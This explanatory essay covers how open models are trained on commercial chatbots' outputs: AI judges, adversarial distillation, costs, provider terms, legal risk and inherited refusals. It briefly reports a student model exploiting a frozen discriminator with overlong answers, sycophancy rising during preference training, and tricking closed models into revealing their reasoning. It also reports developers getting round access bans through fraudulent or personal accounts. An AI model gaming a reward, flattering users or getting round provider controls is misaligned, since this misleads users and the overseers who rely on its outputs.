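A better judge does not guarantee better data. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the research institute Ai2 replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and updated the models that wrote the answers. At first, these changes brought no gains over the older dataset and did some harm. The final recipe combines GPT-judged pairs with pairs that need no judge, in which a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters writes the preferred answer and one with 0.6 billion writes the rejected answer. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the recipe included 125,000 pairs of each kind.

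Rubric scoring gives the judge a separate list of criteria for each prompt. In one template that Lambert reproduces, a model must write 7 to 20 criteria for a science question, with weights of up to 5 for essential points and −1 or −2 for common mistakes. A rubric for the wasp question might give 5 points for telling the reader to get emergency help if breathing becomes difficult, 3 for suggesting a cold compress, and −1 for padding. An answer with the emergency advice and padding but no cold compress would earn 4 of 8 possible points.

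In training, the student writes several answers to the prompt, the judge scores each against the rubric, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, Lambert explains that rubrics spread because they extend this training to tasks with no single correct answer. A commercial chatbot can both write and apply the rubrics. Anthropic has reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek used Claude as a grader.

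Constitutional AI also uses a model to judge answers against written criteria, but the judge is the developer's own model. Anthropic's model first criticised and rewrote its own answers using principles such as "Is the answer truthful?", and Anthropic fine-tuned it on the rewritten versions. A model then compared pairs of answers in place of the contractors. The process used no other company's human feedback. With UltraFeedback, the researchers also wrote the criteria, but wherever a word like "helpful" was open to interpretation, the judge's interpretation depended on OpenAI's training.

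### A reward without verdicts

Developers can buy judgments of answers through OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces as easily as they can buy answers, but each new judgment requires another request. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents generative adversarial distillation, a method developed at Microsoft Research that gives a student model feedback on its own writing using only a fixed set of the teacher's answers.

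This method trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. The discriminator gives each answer y to a prompt a score D(y), and its loss for a teacher's answer y_t and a student's answer y_s is −log σ(D(y_t) − D(y_s)). This is the same loss that reward models use, with the teacher's answer always as the preferred one. The student is rewarded for answers that the discriminator scores as likely to be the teacher's. As the student improves, the discriminator keeps learning to detect the remaining differences.

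The ideal discriminator scores an answer as log[q(y|x)/p(y|x)], plus a constant for each prompt, where q is the teacher's probability of the answer and p is the student's. If the student in the wasp example starts out identical to the teacher's own starting model, the helpful answer scores 1.26, the evasive one −0.74 and the rude one −1.74. The gaps between these scores match the gaps between the original rewards of 2, 0 and −1.

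Raising the student's average score also reduces KL(p ‖ q), the reverse divergence, which suits safety better than the forward one. This doesn't require the teacher's probabilities, because the discriminator estimates the ratio from text alone. A real discriminator only approximates the ratio, and it can penalise a dangerous answer only if the student writes one during training.

Ye and colleagues collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from real chatbot users. They fine-tuned the student on these answers once, then ran two rounds of adversarial training in which the student wrote eight answers to each prompt. They had to keep updating the discriminator, because when they froze it, the student learned within about 300 steps to exploit it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens.

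Their best-known result is for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. After training, it scored 52.1 on 500 held-out prompts, slightly above GPT-5-Chat's 51.7. With ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers, it scored 50.6.

This does not mean that the student had become as good as GPT-5-Chat. The grader, GPT-4o, wrote a reference answer to each prompt, then marked both that answer and the model's out of 10. A follow-up study, *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), defines the score as the model's mark divided by the sum of the two marks, multiplied by 100. If the reference answer got 8, a score of 51.7 would correspond to a mark of about 8.6, and 52.1 to about 8.7. The student had scored 50.0 before any training, so the scale already put it close to its teacher.

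Other choices may have helped the student. Ye and colleagues picked the version of each model with the highest GPT-4o score among those with answers of acceptable length. The trained student's answers averaged 439 tokens against the teacher's 329, and "level of detail" was one of the grading criteria. Human raters did usually prefer the new method's answers to those of the untrained and fine-tuned students, but they never compared the student with GPT-5-Chat.

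In the follow-up, Cui, Zhu and colleagues applied the method to smaller students and used a different judge, Qwen2.5-72B. The results depended heavily on the measure. A student with 3 billion parameters scored 48.4 against the teacher's 51.2, but it beat the reference answer on only 25% of prompts, compared with 53% for GPT-5-Chat. With a third judge, the gap in average score grew from about 3 points to almost 10. On mathematics problems with known answers, the score of a student with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 46.4% to 44.0% after adversarial training, although ordinary fine-tuning lowered its score more.

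Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was also an aligned chatbot before the experiment, so its scores can't show whether a base model would learn good behaviour from GPT-5-Chat. Neither study measured compliance with harmful requests.

### Noisy people and biased judges

Lambert's lecture describes a "colloquial rule of thumb" from early debates that human judges are noisy and model judges are biased. UltraFeedback offers some support for the claim about humans. Three university students compared 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. Any two of them agreed about 56% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. GPT-4 agreed with a single student 59.7% of the time and with the majority of the three 68.6% of the time. Agreement would rise in this way if much of the disagreement came from noise in individual judgments, which a majority vote partly cancels.

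The same experiment shows bias in the judge. On a subset of 266 pairs, GPT-4 gave the new UltraLM an average win rate of 67.3%, close to the students' 64.3%, but it made large errors in opposite directions on individual sets of prompts. On one set GPT-4 counted 61% wins and the students 46%, and on another it counted 57% and they counted 68%. Claude 3 judged the same pairs and gave an average of 76.1%, so replacing GPT-4 with another model can change the average more than replacing it with people.

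Language models used as judges also favour their own style. Lambert cites research in which models preferred their own responses to those of other models. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 is biased towards models distilled from it, and towards long answers even when they may be wrong. These biases affect Zephyr twice, because GPT-4 judged the answers used to train it and then graded the trained model. Some of Zephyr's improvement may come from matching GPT-4's preferences more closely.

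Models are not always consistent judges, which is partly why UltraFeedback had GPT-4 score all four answers together. People have biases too, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that people, like models, may prefer longer answers. Averaging ratings from many people does not remove a bias they share.

Dropping the judge does not remove bias either. In Olmo 3's judge-free pairs, the preferred answers were also longer because larger models write more. Ai2 had to control for length. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement (roughly, going along with a user who is wrong) more than doubled during preference training. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone led to a lower rate than training on the judge-free pairs alone.

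### Why leading laboratories still buy human preferences

Leading laboratories still pay people to compare answers, although a human judgement costs far more than a model's. Academic studies mostly find that AI feedback works about as well as human feedback, but Lambert points out that many of the early studies tested little beyond chat. Nobody has established which kind of feedback is better in which areas.

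One reason to keep paying for human data is that the company with the strongest model has no stronger chatbot to use as a judge. It can use its own model, but then any preference the model has for its own style feeds back into training. Companies also still need people to determine the right answer where models are unreliable. Lambert suggests that human data may also give finer control over a product's behaviour and personality, and that part of its value may lie in the prompts and implicit feedback that come with it, but nobody has properly tested either idea.

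Many developers combine human and AI feedback. In some studies, the best results came from sending the hardest comparisons to people and the rest to a model, and NVIDIA has trained models on a mixture of bought human preference data and AI feedback. Lambert advises newcomers to start with AI feedback and expects larger projects to eventually need human feedback as well.

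## Why start-ups and academics choose this route

The advice to start with AI feedback is based largely on price. In 2026, a judgement from a model costs less than a cent, while one from a person costs at least $1 and, according to Lambert, can cost over $10 per prompt. The cost of human labour also stays about the same from year to year, while models keep getting better and cheaper.

### A budget for 60,000 judgements

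Suppose the small team wants 60,000 judgements, roughly one for each instruction in UltraFeedback. At Lambert's prices, it would pay $60,000 to $600,000 for human judgements or less than $600 for a model's, so the model is at least a hundred times cheaper.

Both figures are rough. A contractor who ranks four answers to one prompt produces six pairs, so $10 for the prompt is $1.67 per pair. But contractors often disagree, and a team that wanted three opinions on every pair to average out the noise would pay $180,000 to $1.8 million. The price of machine feedback also varies, because GPT-4o is an old model and a newer one that reasons at length before each verdict uses many more paid tokens.

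The budget also leaves out most of the work, such as writing or collecting prompts, generating the answers to compare, filtering out bad data and running the training, including failed runs. If this work cost $20,000, the whole project would cost $80,000 to $620,000 with human judges and about $20,600 with a model. At the low end, the model's cost advantage would shrink from a hundredfold to about fourfold.

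Failed training runs cost little when the student model is small. Zephyr's preference training took 32 to 64 GPU-hours, or $80 to $160 at an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour. A team could afford dozens of failures at that price, as long as it didn't have to buy new human judgements each time.

Chatbot answers are no longer always cheap to buy, because datasets have grown so much. Lambert estimates that Alpaca's data comes to about 10 million tokens, the data for Ai2's Tülu 3 to about 500 million, and OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 dataset of worked reasoning, to about 10 billion. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, that much text from a commercial chatbot would cost about $100, $5,000 and $100,000 respectively. Almost anyone can afford enough data to copy a chatbot's manner, though the amount needed to copy long reasoning may be too expensive for some.

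### Reasons other than price

Speed matters almost as much as price to a group that is still working out what it wants. If the team discovers that its scoring instructions reward padding, it can change a sentence and have the chatbot score everything again for another $600 or less. With contractors, it would have to rewrite the guidelines, explain the change and wait for new judgements. Lambert says cheap AI feedback opened RLHF to many experimenters who could not previously afford it.

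Somebody also has to recruit the contractors, write their instructions and check their work. A start-up with five employees may have nobody to spare for this, even if it has the money.

The chatbot's answers are also usually better than those the team could buy from people. Lambert writes that models overtook human writers within a year or two of GPT-3.5, and that stronger models now write better answers than most people can provide at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems.

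A better answer can still be bad training data for a particular student model. The Decoder's *How ChatGPT data poisons open-source models* reports a 2023 warning from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Training a base model to answer that the Han Solo film is called *Solo* teaches it to answer correctly if it has already learned the title, but otherwise it may learn to give an answer even when it lacks the information. A large chatbot has learned many facts that a small student model hasn't, so its answers may contain thousands of such examples. Human writers can cause the same problem, since they also know things that the student model hasn't learned. Schulman suggested reinforcement learning, with or without human feedback, as a remedy.

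Academics also choose this route because it lets other people check and reuse their work. Once a group publishes its prompts, answers and scores, anyone can train on them, as the Zephyr team did with UltraFeedback. The same is true of human judgements, but with a chatbot, another laboratory can also send new answers to the same judge with the same instructions, which is hard to do with a particular group of contractors. This is possible only while the provider keeps the model available and unchanged. A study that used a commercial chatbot in 2023 may be impossible to repeat exactly today, although other researchers can still train on its published dataset.

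Finally, buying a chatbot's answers is a way to rent computing power. Interconnects calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute for anyone". A research cluster requires a very large financial commitment, whereas an API charges only for use. Olmo 3's developers produced synthetic data using millions of GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer and through cloud credits from a US research programme. They did not own that many GPUs or have the cash to buy them. Much of the computing for synthetic data goes into cleaning up and refining existing text, which takes a lot of processing to produce a few good training tokens.

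A developer can rent only some of the computing this way. In reinforcement learning, the student model has to generate its own answers, which takes most of the computing. The team can pay a chatbot to grade those answers but still needs its own hardware, or a rented cluster, to produce them.

### Writing the data by hand

Some developers have avoided commercial chatbots altogether. In the OpenAssistant project, more than 13,000 volunteers wrote about 160,000 messages in 35 languages and rated one another's work. At the software company Databricks, more than 5,000 employees wrote about 15,000 prompts and answers in March and April 2023. The company used this data to train Dolly 2.0 and then released it for anyone to use, including commercially.

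Neither project paid a market price per answer, but the work still took time. If each Databricks example took 20 minutes, the whole set took 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's full-time work. That dataset was less than a third the size of Alpaca's. Few start-ups have 5,000 employees to ask, and volunteers need a cause they care about and somebody to organise them.

In return, these developers got data that no chatbot provider could restrict. They also avoided copying ChatGPT's mistakes. The Decoder describes a possible echo chamber, in which OpenAI's models and the open models trained on their outputs fill the web with similar text and reinforce one another's errors and biases.

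### What the providers' terms allow

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let customers keep the text their chatbots write, but restrict its use for training other models. None makes a general exception for academic or non-commercial work.

OpenAI's services agreement covers businesses and API customers. The May 2025 version, which OpenAI has since updated, forbids customers from using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI's products, with two exceptions. Customers may train models that mainly classify or organise data, provided they don't distribute or sell them, and they may use output to fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its paid services. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual ChatGPT users, contain the same ban without those exceptions and also forbid users from extracting output automatically.

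Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers may not use Claude to train competing models unless Anthropic expressly approves, and may not help anyone else to do so. Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows customers to train tools for tasks such as sentiment analysis, search and summarisation, but not general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended writing. The page also prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models". Taken literally, this would rule out most of the tools it permits, because training a sentiment classifier on Claude's labels uses those labels as targets.

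Google's rules depend on the product. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (Google, 2026) forbid developers to use the API to develop models that compete with it. Google's general terms (2026) prohibit using AI-generated content from its services to develop any machine learning model, even one that does not compete with Google's. If the two documents conflict, the terms for the specific service prevail.

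If the small team released its wasp-sting chatbot to the public as a general assistant, the team would probably break all three providers' rules. A private classifier that sorts medical questions by urgency would be allowed under OpenAI's business agreement and fits Anthropic's examples. A reward model trained on GPT's verdicts is a harder case. It might count as a classifier if the team never released it, but its purpose would be to train a chatbot. It is also arguable whether a small model that a university gives away for research competes with ChatGPT, because OpenAI's agreement doesn't define competition.

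### Contract, copyright and trade secrets

Breaking a provider's terms is mainly a contract issue. American courts have sometimes enforced contracts over material that copyright does not protect. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, an article in a legal newsletter for developers, cites *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, in which the court upheld a software licence that restricted the use of uncopyrightable data. In *Bowers v. Baystate*, the court enforced a contractual ban on reverse engineering and rejected the argument that federal copyright law overrode it, though neither case involved a language model.

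A contract generally binds only those who accept it. Hartford argues in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* that a customer owns the output and can publish it under an open licence, and that OpenAI's restrictions do not carry over to the published data. OpenAI's agreement gives this some support, because it defines output as the chatbot's response to the customer's own input and excludes responses generated for other users. Read literally, the ban would not stop even an OpenAI customer from training on a dataset that somebody else had collected and published.

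Anthropic's ban concerns access to Claude, so it may not apply to someone who only downloads old answers, either. The person who published them has less protection, because Anthropic also forbids customers to support another party's attempt to train a competing model. Google's general ban covers AI-generated content from its services and doesn't specify who must have requested it, so it may also apply to published datasets, at least for people who have accepted Google's terms.

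Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, a small customer faces mostly modest penalties. Either company can suspend the account. Anthropic limits damages to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, so a team that had spent $600 would owe no more than that. OpenAI sets a similar limit but lifts it for wilful misconduct, which might include knowingly breaking the ban. Anthropic can also seek a court order, and an order to stop using the model could do far more damage than a $600 bill to a start-up with no other product. Both companies send most disputes to arbitration, which is usually private, so a case might never produce a public ruling.

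Copyright gives the provider a much weaker claim. Legal Layer cites Louis Tompros, who teaches intellectual property at Harvard Law School, for the point that copyright protects human creations. A chatbot's answer may therefore have no copyright owner. OpenAI also assigns any rights it has in the output to the customer, so suing that customer for copying it would be awkward. Anthropic assigns its rights on the condition that the customer complies with its terms, but taking them back would achieve little if the answer was never protected by copyright.

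The trade secret claim is more serious and less certain. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Legal Layer suggests that the secret here is the chatbot's learned behaviour and the parameters that encode it, which a customer gets at through the answers. US law generally allows reverse engineering, meaning that someone who buys a product may take it apart and use what they find. Legal Layer argues that a customer who accepts a ban on distillation and knowingly breaks it loses this protection, because the customer was allowed to have the answers only on certain conditions.

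The closest precedent in the article is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a court held a competitor liable for using bots to collect tens of millions of quotes from a public insurance website, although anyone could look up a single quote for free. The competitor rebuilt the website's database one record at a time, whereas a student model estimates how its teacher behaves, which looks much more like ordinary reverse engineering. Legal Layer concedes that this is a good argument and that no court has tested it.

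The legal risk would depend largely on how the developer got the answers. A trade secret claim would be stronger if the developer used fake accounts, stolen credentials or tricks to evade usage limits. A team that openly used its own account and paid its bills would mostly face a claim for breach of contract. A developer who trained on answers already circulating online would be the hardest to hold liable. Trade secret law can extend to people who knew, or had reason to know, that someone else had obtained the material improperly. However, Legal Layer considers this extremely difficult to prove once others have cleaned and repackaged a dataset.

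The European Union's rules on this point are similar. They treat reverse engineering as lawful but allow a contract to forbid it.

### How providers have enforced the terms

According to the newsletter Interconnects, American academics and open-model developers worried a lot about these restrictions and debated them in 2022 and 2023, and the worry died down only later in 2024. Interconnects reported that, as of February 2026, no provider had taken action against any of the smaller model builders. Another newsletter, Data Leverage, had found no major enforcement in January 2025, although many people in the field already assumed that developers were training on restricted outputs. The accusations OpenAI and Anthropic made in early 2026 concerned large Chinese developers.

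This record makes a lawsuit against a university laboratory look unlikely, but it doesn't make the terms void. Providers can close an account without announcing it publicly, and OpenAI states that delaying enforcement of its terms does not waive its right to enforce them later. A start-up has more reason to worry than a laboratory, because an investor or buyer may ask where its training data came from. Legal Layer recommends recording the source of every model and dataset, and provides a contract clause in which a model's supplier guarantees that nobody broke another company's terms to build it.

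Some developers use an open-weight teacher instead, but they still have to read the licence. DeepSeek released the parameters of its R1 model under the MIT licence, which imposes very few conditions. Meta's original Llama 3 licence was stricter. According to Legal Layer, a developer who trained another model on Llama 3's outputs in mid-2024 broke that licence.

### The dispute over the restrictions

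Anthropic gives both commercial and safety reasons for its restrictions. The commercial reason is that customers who train rival chatbots on Claude's answers use Anthropic's investment to compete with it. This is a familiar free-rider argument. If one company spends millions on human feedback and competitors can get much of the benefit for a few thousand dollars, companies have less reason to pay for the feedback. The argument is weaker when the new model is no substitute for the original, as with most academic models.

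The safety reasons are that, according to Anthropic, models trained on Claude's outputs lack its safeguards, and that Anthropic cannot monitor how people use those models. The rules fit the commercial reason better than the safety ones. Anthropic's examples distinguish permitted from prohibited models by what the models do, and a general-purpose chatbot is prohibited however carefully its developer has tested it. OpenAI's ban and the one in Google's API terms also depend on whether a model competes.

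Critics accuse the providers of inconsistency. Data Leverage points out that these companies claim the right to train on almost anything they can obtain, but deny competitors the right to train on their models' outputs. None of them had published a full account of its training data. Data Leverage also cites unsealed documents from a case against Meta, which suggest that leading laboratories trained on pirated works. For OpenAI and Mistral, the quoted evidence was only word of mouth.

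The providers' best reply is that their customers agreed to the restriction. That matters in contract law, but fairness arguably favours the people whose writing ended up in the training data, most of whom never agreed to anything.

American courts have not settled how much weight to give to competition between a model and the material it was trained on. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a court rejected a defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission, partly because Ross had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool. In cases against Anthropic and Meta, two other courts found that training a generative model on copyrighted works was highly transformative and therefore fair. Giving more weight to competition would strengthen chatbot providers' complaints against developers who copy them, but also the complaints of authors whose work the chatbots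 replace. If courts focus on transformation instead, developers who train on chatbot outputs can use the providers' own defence. Data Leverage suggests that the providers' terms are hard to enforce partly because suing a sympathetic small developer would draw attention to this conflict.

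## Who does it in the United States

American universities and non-profits have openly trained models on commercial chatbots' answers since 2023, and they usually publish the data. Companies disclose less. The start-up Thinking Machines has named one of its teacher models, but the evidence about Elon Musk's company xAI comes from court proceedings and press reports.

### Self-Instruct and Alpaca

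Alpaca's method comes from *Self-Instruct*, a paper that Yizhong Wang and colleagues published in December 2022. They wrote 175 example tasks by hand, then showed GPT-3 eight tasks at a time and had it continue the list. GPT-3 also wrote answers to the new tasks, and a filter threw out any instruction that closely resembled an earlier one. They added the remaining tasks to the pool of examples for later prompts, and the pool grew to about 52,000 instructions. In a sample of 200, 92% of the instructions made sense, but only 58% of the answers were correct.

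The teacher here was a base model, so its answers didn't reflect any human feedback. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on its own output, and its score on a standard test of unfamiliar tasks rose by 33 percentage points, almost to the level of an early InstructGPT. Apart from the 175 seed tasks, all the training data came from GPT-3 itself. Much of instruction-following therefore seems to need only examples in the right format, so a student model can follow instructions well without having absorbed its teacher's human feedback.

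Stanford's Alpaca team started from the same 175 seeds but used text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, as the teacher. They simplified the procedure and asked for 20 new tasks at a time. According to the technology site TechTalks, generating the 52,000 examples cost $500. Fine-tuning the smallest version of Meta's base model LLaMA took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100, for a total of about $600.

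Members of the Alpaca team compared their model's answers with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. With so few comparisons, the margin of error is about plus or minus seven percentage points. Most of the test prompts also resembled the short tasks in the training data. The team warned that Alpaca lacked adequate safety measures, and they used OpenAI's content filter in their public demonstration.

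### Conversations that users had shared

Vicuna and Koala, two models from the spring of 2023, used conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT as training data. TechTalks counted more than 275,000 examples there. The Vicuna team, drawn from several universities, used 70,000 of them, without paying OpenAI for the answers, to fine-tune LLaMA.

This gave the team questions from real users, but no control over what the questions covered. TechTalks points out that people tend to post odd or entertaining exchanges, while a developer often needs mundane ones. Posting an answer also weakly suggests that the person found it worth reading, though some people post answers because the answers are bad. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answers as good as or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the test questions.

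The Koala team at the University of California, Berkeley, came closer to testing borrowed feedback against published human feedback. They trained one version of the model on shared ChatGPT conversations and a public set of questions answered by both ChatGPT and people. For another version, they added several open datasets, including human preference data released by Anthropic and OpenAI. About 100 people compared the models' answers, and the version without the extra data did slightly better. This suggests why academics were content with ChatGPT's answers, but it doesn't show that human preferences are useless, because the added datasets varied in quality and purpose.

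Gudibande and colleagues, also at Berkeley, soon found that models of this kind had copied ChatGPT's manner much better than its knowledge.

### From short answers to long reasoning

Open datasets have grown about a thousandfold since Alpaca, mostly because the answers became longer. The prompt and token counts below are Lambert's estimates.

| Dataset | Main teachers | Prompts | Tokens | Tokens per prompt |
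|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (2023) | text-davinci-003 | 52,000 | 10 million | 190 |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | GPT-4o and other models, with some human-written data | 1 million | 500 million | 500 |
| OpenThoughts 3 (2025) | QwQ-32B | 1.2 million | 10 billion | 8,300 |

For Tülu 3, Ai2 used GPT-4o to write new mathematics and instruction-following examples, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write Python code. It also used older datasets, some written by people. Roughly 110,000 of the prompts came from collections designed to teach a model when to refuse and when not to, so Ai2 deliberately added some of the coverage that the argument depends on.

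A student model could learn a great deal about solving equations from OpenThoughts 3, a dataset from a group of universities and start-ups, but it would see hardly any requests that a chatbot would refuse. The dataset's 10 billion tokens consist of about 850,000 examples of mathematics, 250,000 of code and 100,000 of science. The group collected 16 answers to each question, so the dataset has only about 75,000 different questions, not many more than Alpaca.

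The group's main student was a Qwen model that Alibaba had already aligned, so any good behaviour it showed afterwards might have come from Alibaba's training. Olmo 3 is a clearer case because Ai2 trained the base model itself. Olmo 3 learned much of its reasoning from Chinese models, because Ai2 reused OpenThoughts data and had Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1 write more reasoning examples. It also learned some of its preferences from GPT-4.1, an American model that Ai2 kept as a judge.

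### The strongest model is often not the best teacher

The OpenThoughts group chose QwQ-32B as its teacher by experiment. Models trained on its outputs did better than models trained on R1's, although R1 is about 20 times larger and scored higher on some of the same tests. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the OpenThoughts and Olmo teams both had a very hard time changing their recipes to use the strongest models, and that the best teacher is often "a smaller, surprising model". Lambert worked on Olmo 3, so the account of Olmo is first-hand.

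Nobody has a full explanation. One possibility is that a small model can't represent how a very strong model solves a problem, but can follow the steps a weaker teacher takes.

The finding matters for alignment mainly because of how developers pick teachers. A team that tries several and keeps the one that most improves mathematics scores has not checked which of them refuses sensibly, so the student may pick up safety habits from a model that nobody chose for its safety. The best mathematics teacher could also be a poor teacher of refusals. The OpenThoughts experiments didn't test this, because they covered only mathematics, code and science.

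Lambert also concludes that imitating a teacher now serves mostly to start a model off, especially in a new domain, while reinforcement learning supplies a growing share of the final performance. A developer who has the starting data, about a million prompts with good answers, still has to do a lot of filtering and further training. Getting the prompts is often the hardest part, and a developer can't simply copy them from the teacher.

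### Inkling

The clearest disclosure by an American company comes from Thinking Machines, the start-up led by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, which released the large open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. The company trained the base model from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, then fine-tuned it on synthetic data from open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) also reported this.

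Inkling is therefore a case of training on outputs, and its student was a true base model. Thinking Machines adds that the first fine-tuning used only a small fraction of the computing, but it could still have had a large influence. Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, and it changed the model's behaviour enormously.

The reinforcement learning that followed probably matters more. Inkling made over 30 million attempts at tasks. On difficult questions, one automated grader checked its answers against a rubric and another searched the web to verify their claims. During this training, Inkling's written reasoning became terser and lost much of its grammar, although Thinking Machines had not directly rewarded this brevity. Reinforcement learning can therefore change a reasoning style that a model acquired earlier. The company also trained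 Inkling to follow its own specification of safe behaviour, so if Inkling refuses a dangerous request, outsiders cannot tell whether Kimi's answers had anything to do with it.

Even this disclosure was voluntary. In its *Training Data Documentation*, a formal statement about its datasets in general, Thinking Machines says that it generates and uses synthetic data but does not name Kimi or any other teacher.

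### Composer 2.5

Cursor, the maker of a popular code editor, also used Kimi K2.5, but it took the model's parameters and trained them further. Cursor states this openly in *Introducing Composer 2.5*, and the Cursor Research Team explains the choice in the earlier *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor compared candidate models on how well they predicted its own code, what they knew about programming and how well they kept track of a program's state. It also considered how efficiently they ran, but did not list safety among its criteria.

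A developer who trains on a teacher model's outputs sees its behaviour only on the prompts they send, while one who downloads the parameters gets the whole model, including its responses to requests that nobody has tried. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot released checkpoints, or saved versions, that had already been through post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. If Cursor started from one of these, it did not need to copy Kimi's refusals from examples, because the model already had them. It is uncertain whether those refusals survived Cursor's further training on code.

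Cursor trained the model further on a large body of mostly code, added a short stage of supervised fine-tuning, and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks, rewarding good communication as well as working code. Cursor says that 85% of the computing budget for Composer 2.5 went to extra training and reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional pretraining and fine-tuning data as undisclosed. Some of that data could have come from another company's chatbot, but there is no evidence that it did.

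Composer 2.5's training uses distillation, with the model as its own teacher. Suppose the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist during a long programming task. Cursor inserts a hint there, such as a list of the available tools, and recalculates the model's next-token probabilities. With the hint, the probability of calling the missing tool might fall from 30% to 2%. Cursor then trains the model to match these new probabilities without the hint. This is logit distillation on the student's own writing, and it works here because Cursor has all the probabilities. Another company's feedback could enter this step only through whatever wrote the hint. Lambert's lecture describes a judge that looks for common mistakes and supplies the hints.

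Cursor's use of Kimi also became public in stages. Willison (2026) reproduces a message that Moonshot posted on 20 March 2026, after reports that Composer 2 was based on its model. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said Cursor had access to the model through an authorised commercial partnership with the hosting company Fireworks AI.

Cursor has since begun training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. In June 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor, a deal mentioned in the headline of *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*. Cursor's *Composer* page now carries the name Grok Build, after xAI's chatbot Grok.

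### xAI and its rivals' chatbots

The evidence that xAI trained on OpenAI's models comes from Musk's testimony in the spring of 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI. A lawyer for OpenAI asked whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. According to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models*, Musk replied that AI companies generally do this, and answered "Partly" when the lawyer asked if that meant yes.

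This is sworn evidence from the head of the company, and Musk had little to gain by inventing it. But one word doesn't show which Grok models were involved, how much data xAI used or whether the data included any refusals. Musk's remark about other companies is much weaker evidence, because it made xAI's conduct look normal and he gave no details.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs* cites a story in The Information that xAI trained its coding model directly on Claude's answers for months. Anthropic cut off xAI's official access to Claude in January 2026, but engineers reportedly continued through personal accounts and an intermediary called Blackbox AI. The claim rests on press reporting rather than an admission by xAI. Even if the report is correct, answers about code would have taught xAI's model little about when to refuse.

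### Why American developers turned to Chinese teachers

In 2023, the obvious teacher model for an American developer was one of OpenAI's, but by 2026 it was often a Chinese open-weight model. One technical reason, according to Lambert's lecture, is that commercial interfaces now hide the reasoning that developers want their student models to learn. Developers can try to trick a closed model into revealing it, or run an open-weight model and read its full output. Lambert suggests that open models may also be easier to learn from because developers can modify them.

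The other reason is legal. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that Thinking Machines could lawfully learn from Kimi, while the providers' terms forbid the same use of GPT or Claude. The venture capital firm argues that this leaves American companies dependent on China for models they can own and adapt. It proposes that leading American laboratories sell training rights to approved companies, perhaps for models somewhat behind their newest ones, and limit which capabilities buyers may copy. Sequoia invests in companies that would benefit from such access, but its account of the incentives fits what Thinking Machines did.

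Sequoia also cites a report called ATOM, in which Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. That share measures how often developers build on Qwen's parameters, so it can't show how many train on its answers. A team could build on Qwen's parameters and train on GPT's answers, or the reverse.

### When the teacher may have been a student

Moonshot may itself have trained Kimi K2.5 on the outputs of American chatbots. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains*, 2026). In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). Both are allegations by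 competitors, and neither establishes how much of K2.5's behaviour, if any, came from an American model.

*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes borrowing in both directions. Thinking Machines trained Inkling on Kimi's answers. If the allegations are true of K2.5, Moonshot had trained Kimi on some of Claude's answers, which contractors in the United States had shaped. Inkling could then carry a trace of Anthropic's human feedback even if none of its own training data came from Claude.

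The trace would probably be faint for refusals. Each developer chooses its own prompts, and a behaviour missing from either selection is not passed on directly. If Moonshot asked Claude mainly about code, Kimi's refusals would come mostly from Moonshot's own training. Even if the prompts covered every behaviour, differences between teacher and student can add up. If refusal rates could differ by up to 10 percentage points at each step, an American chatbot that refuses 95% of harmful requests could have a Chinese student that refuses 85%, which could in turn have an American student that refuses 75%. The errors could also cancel, or a later developer could train the refusals back in.

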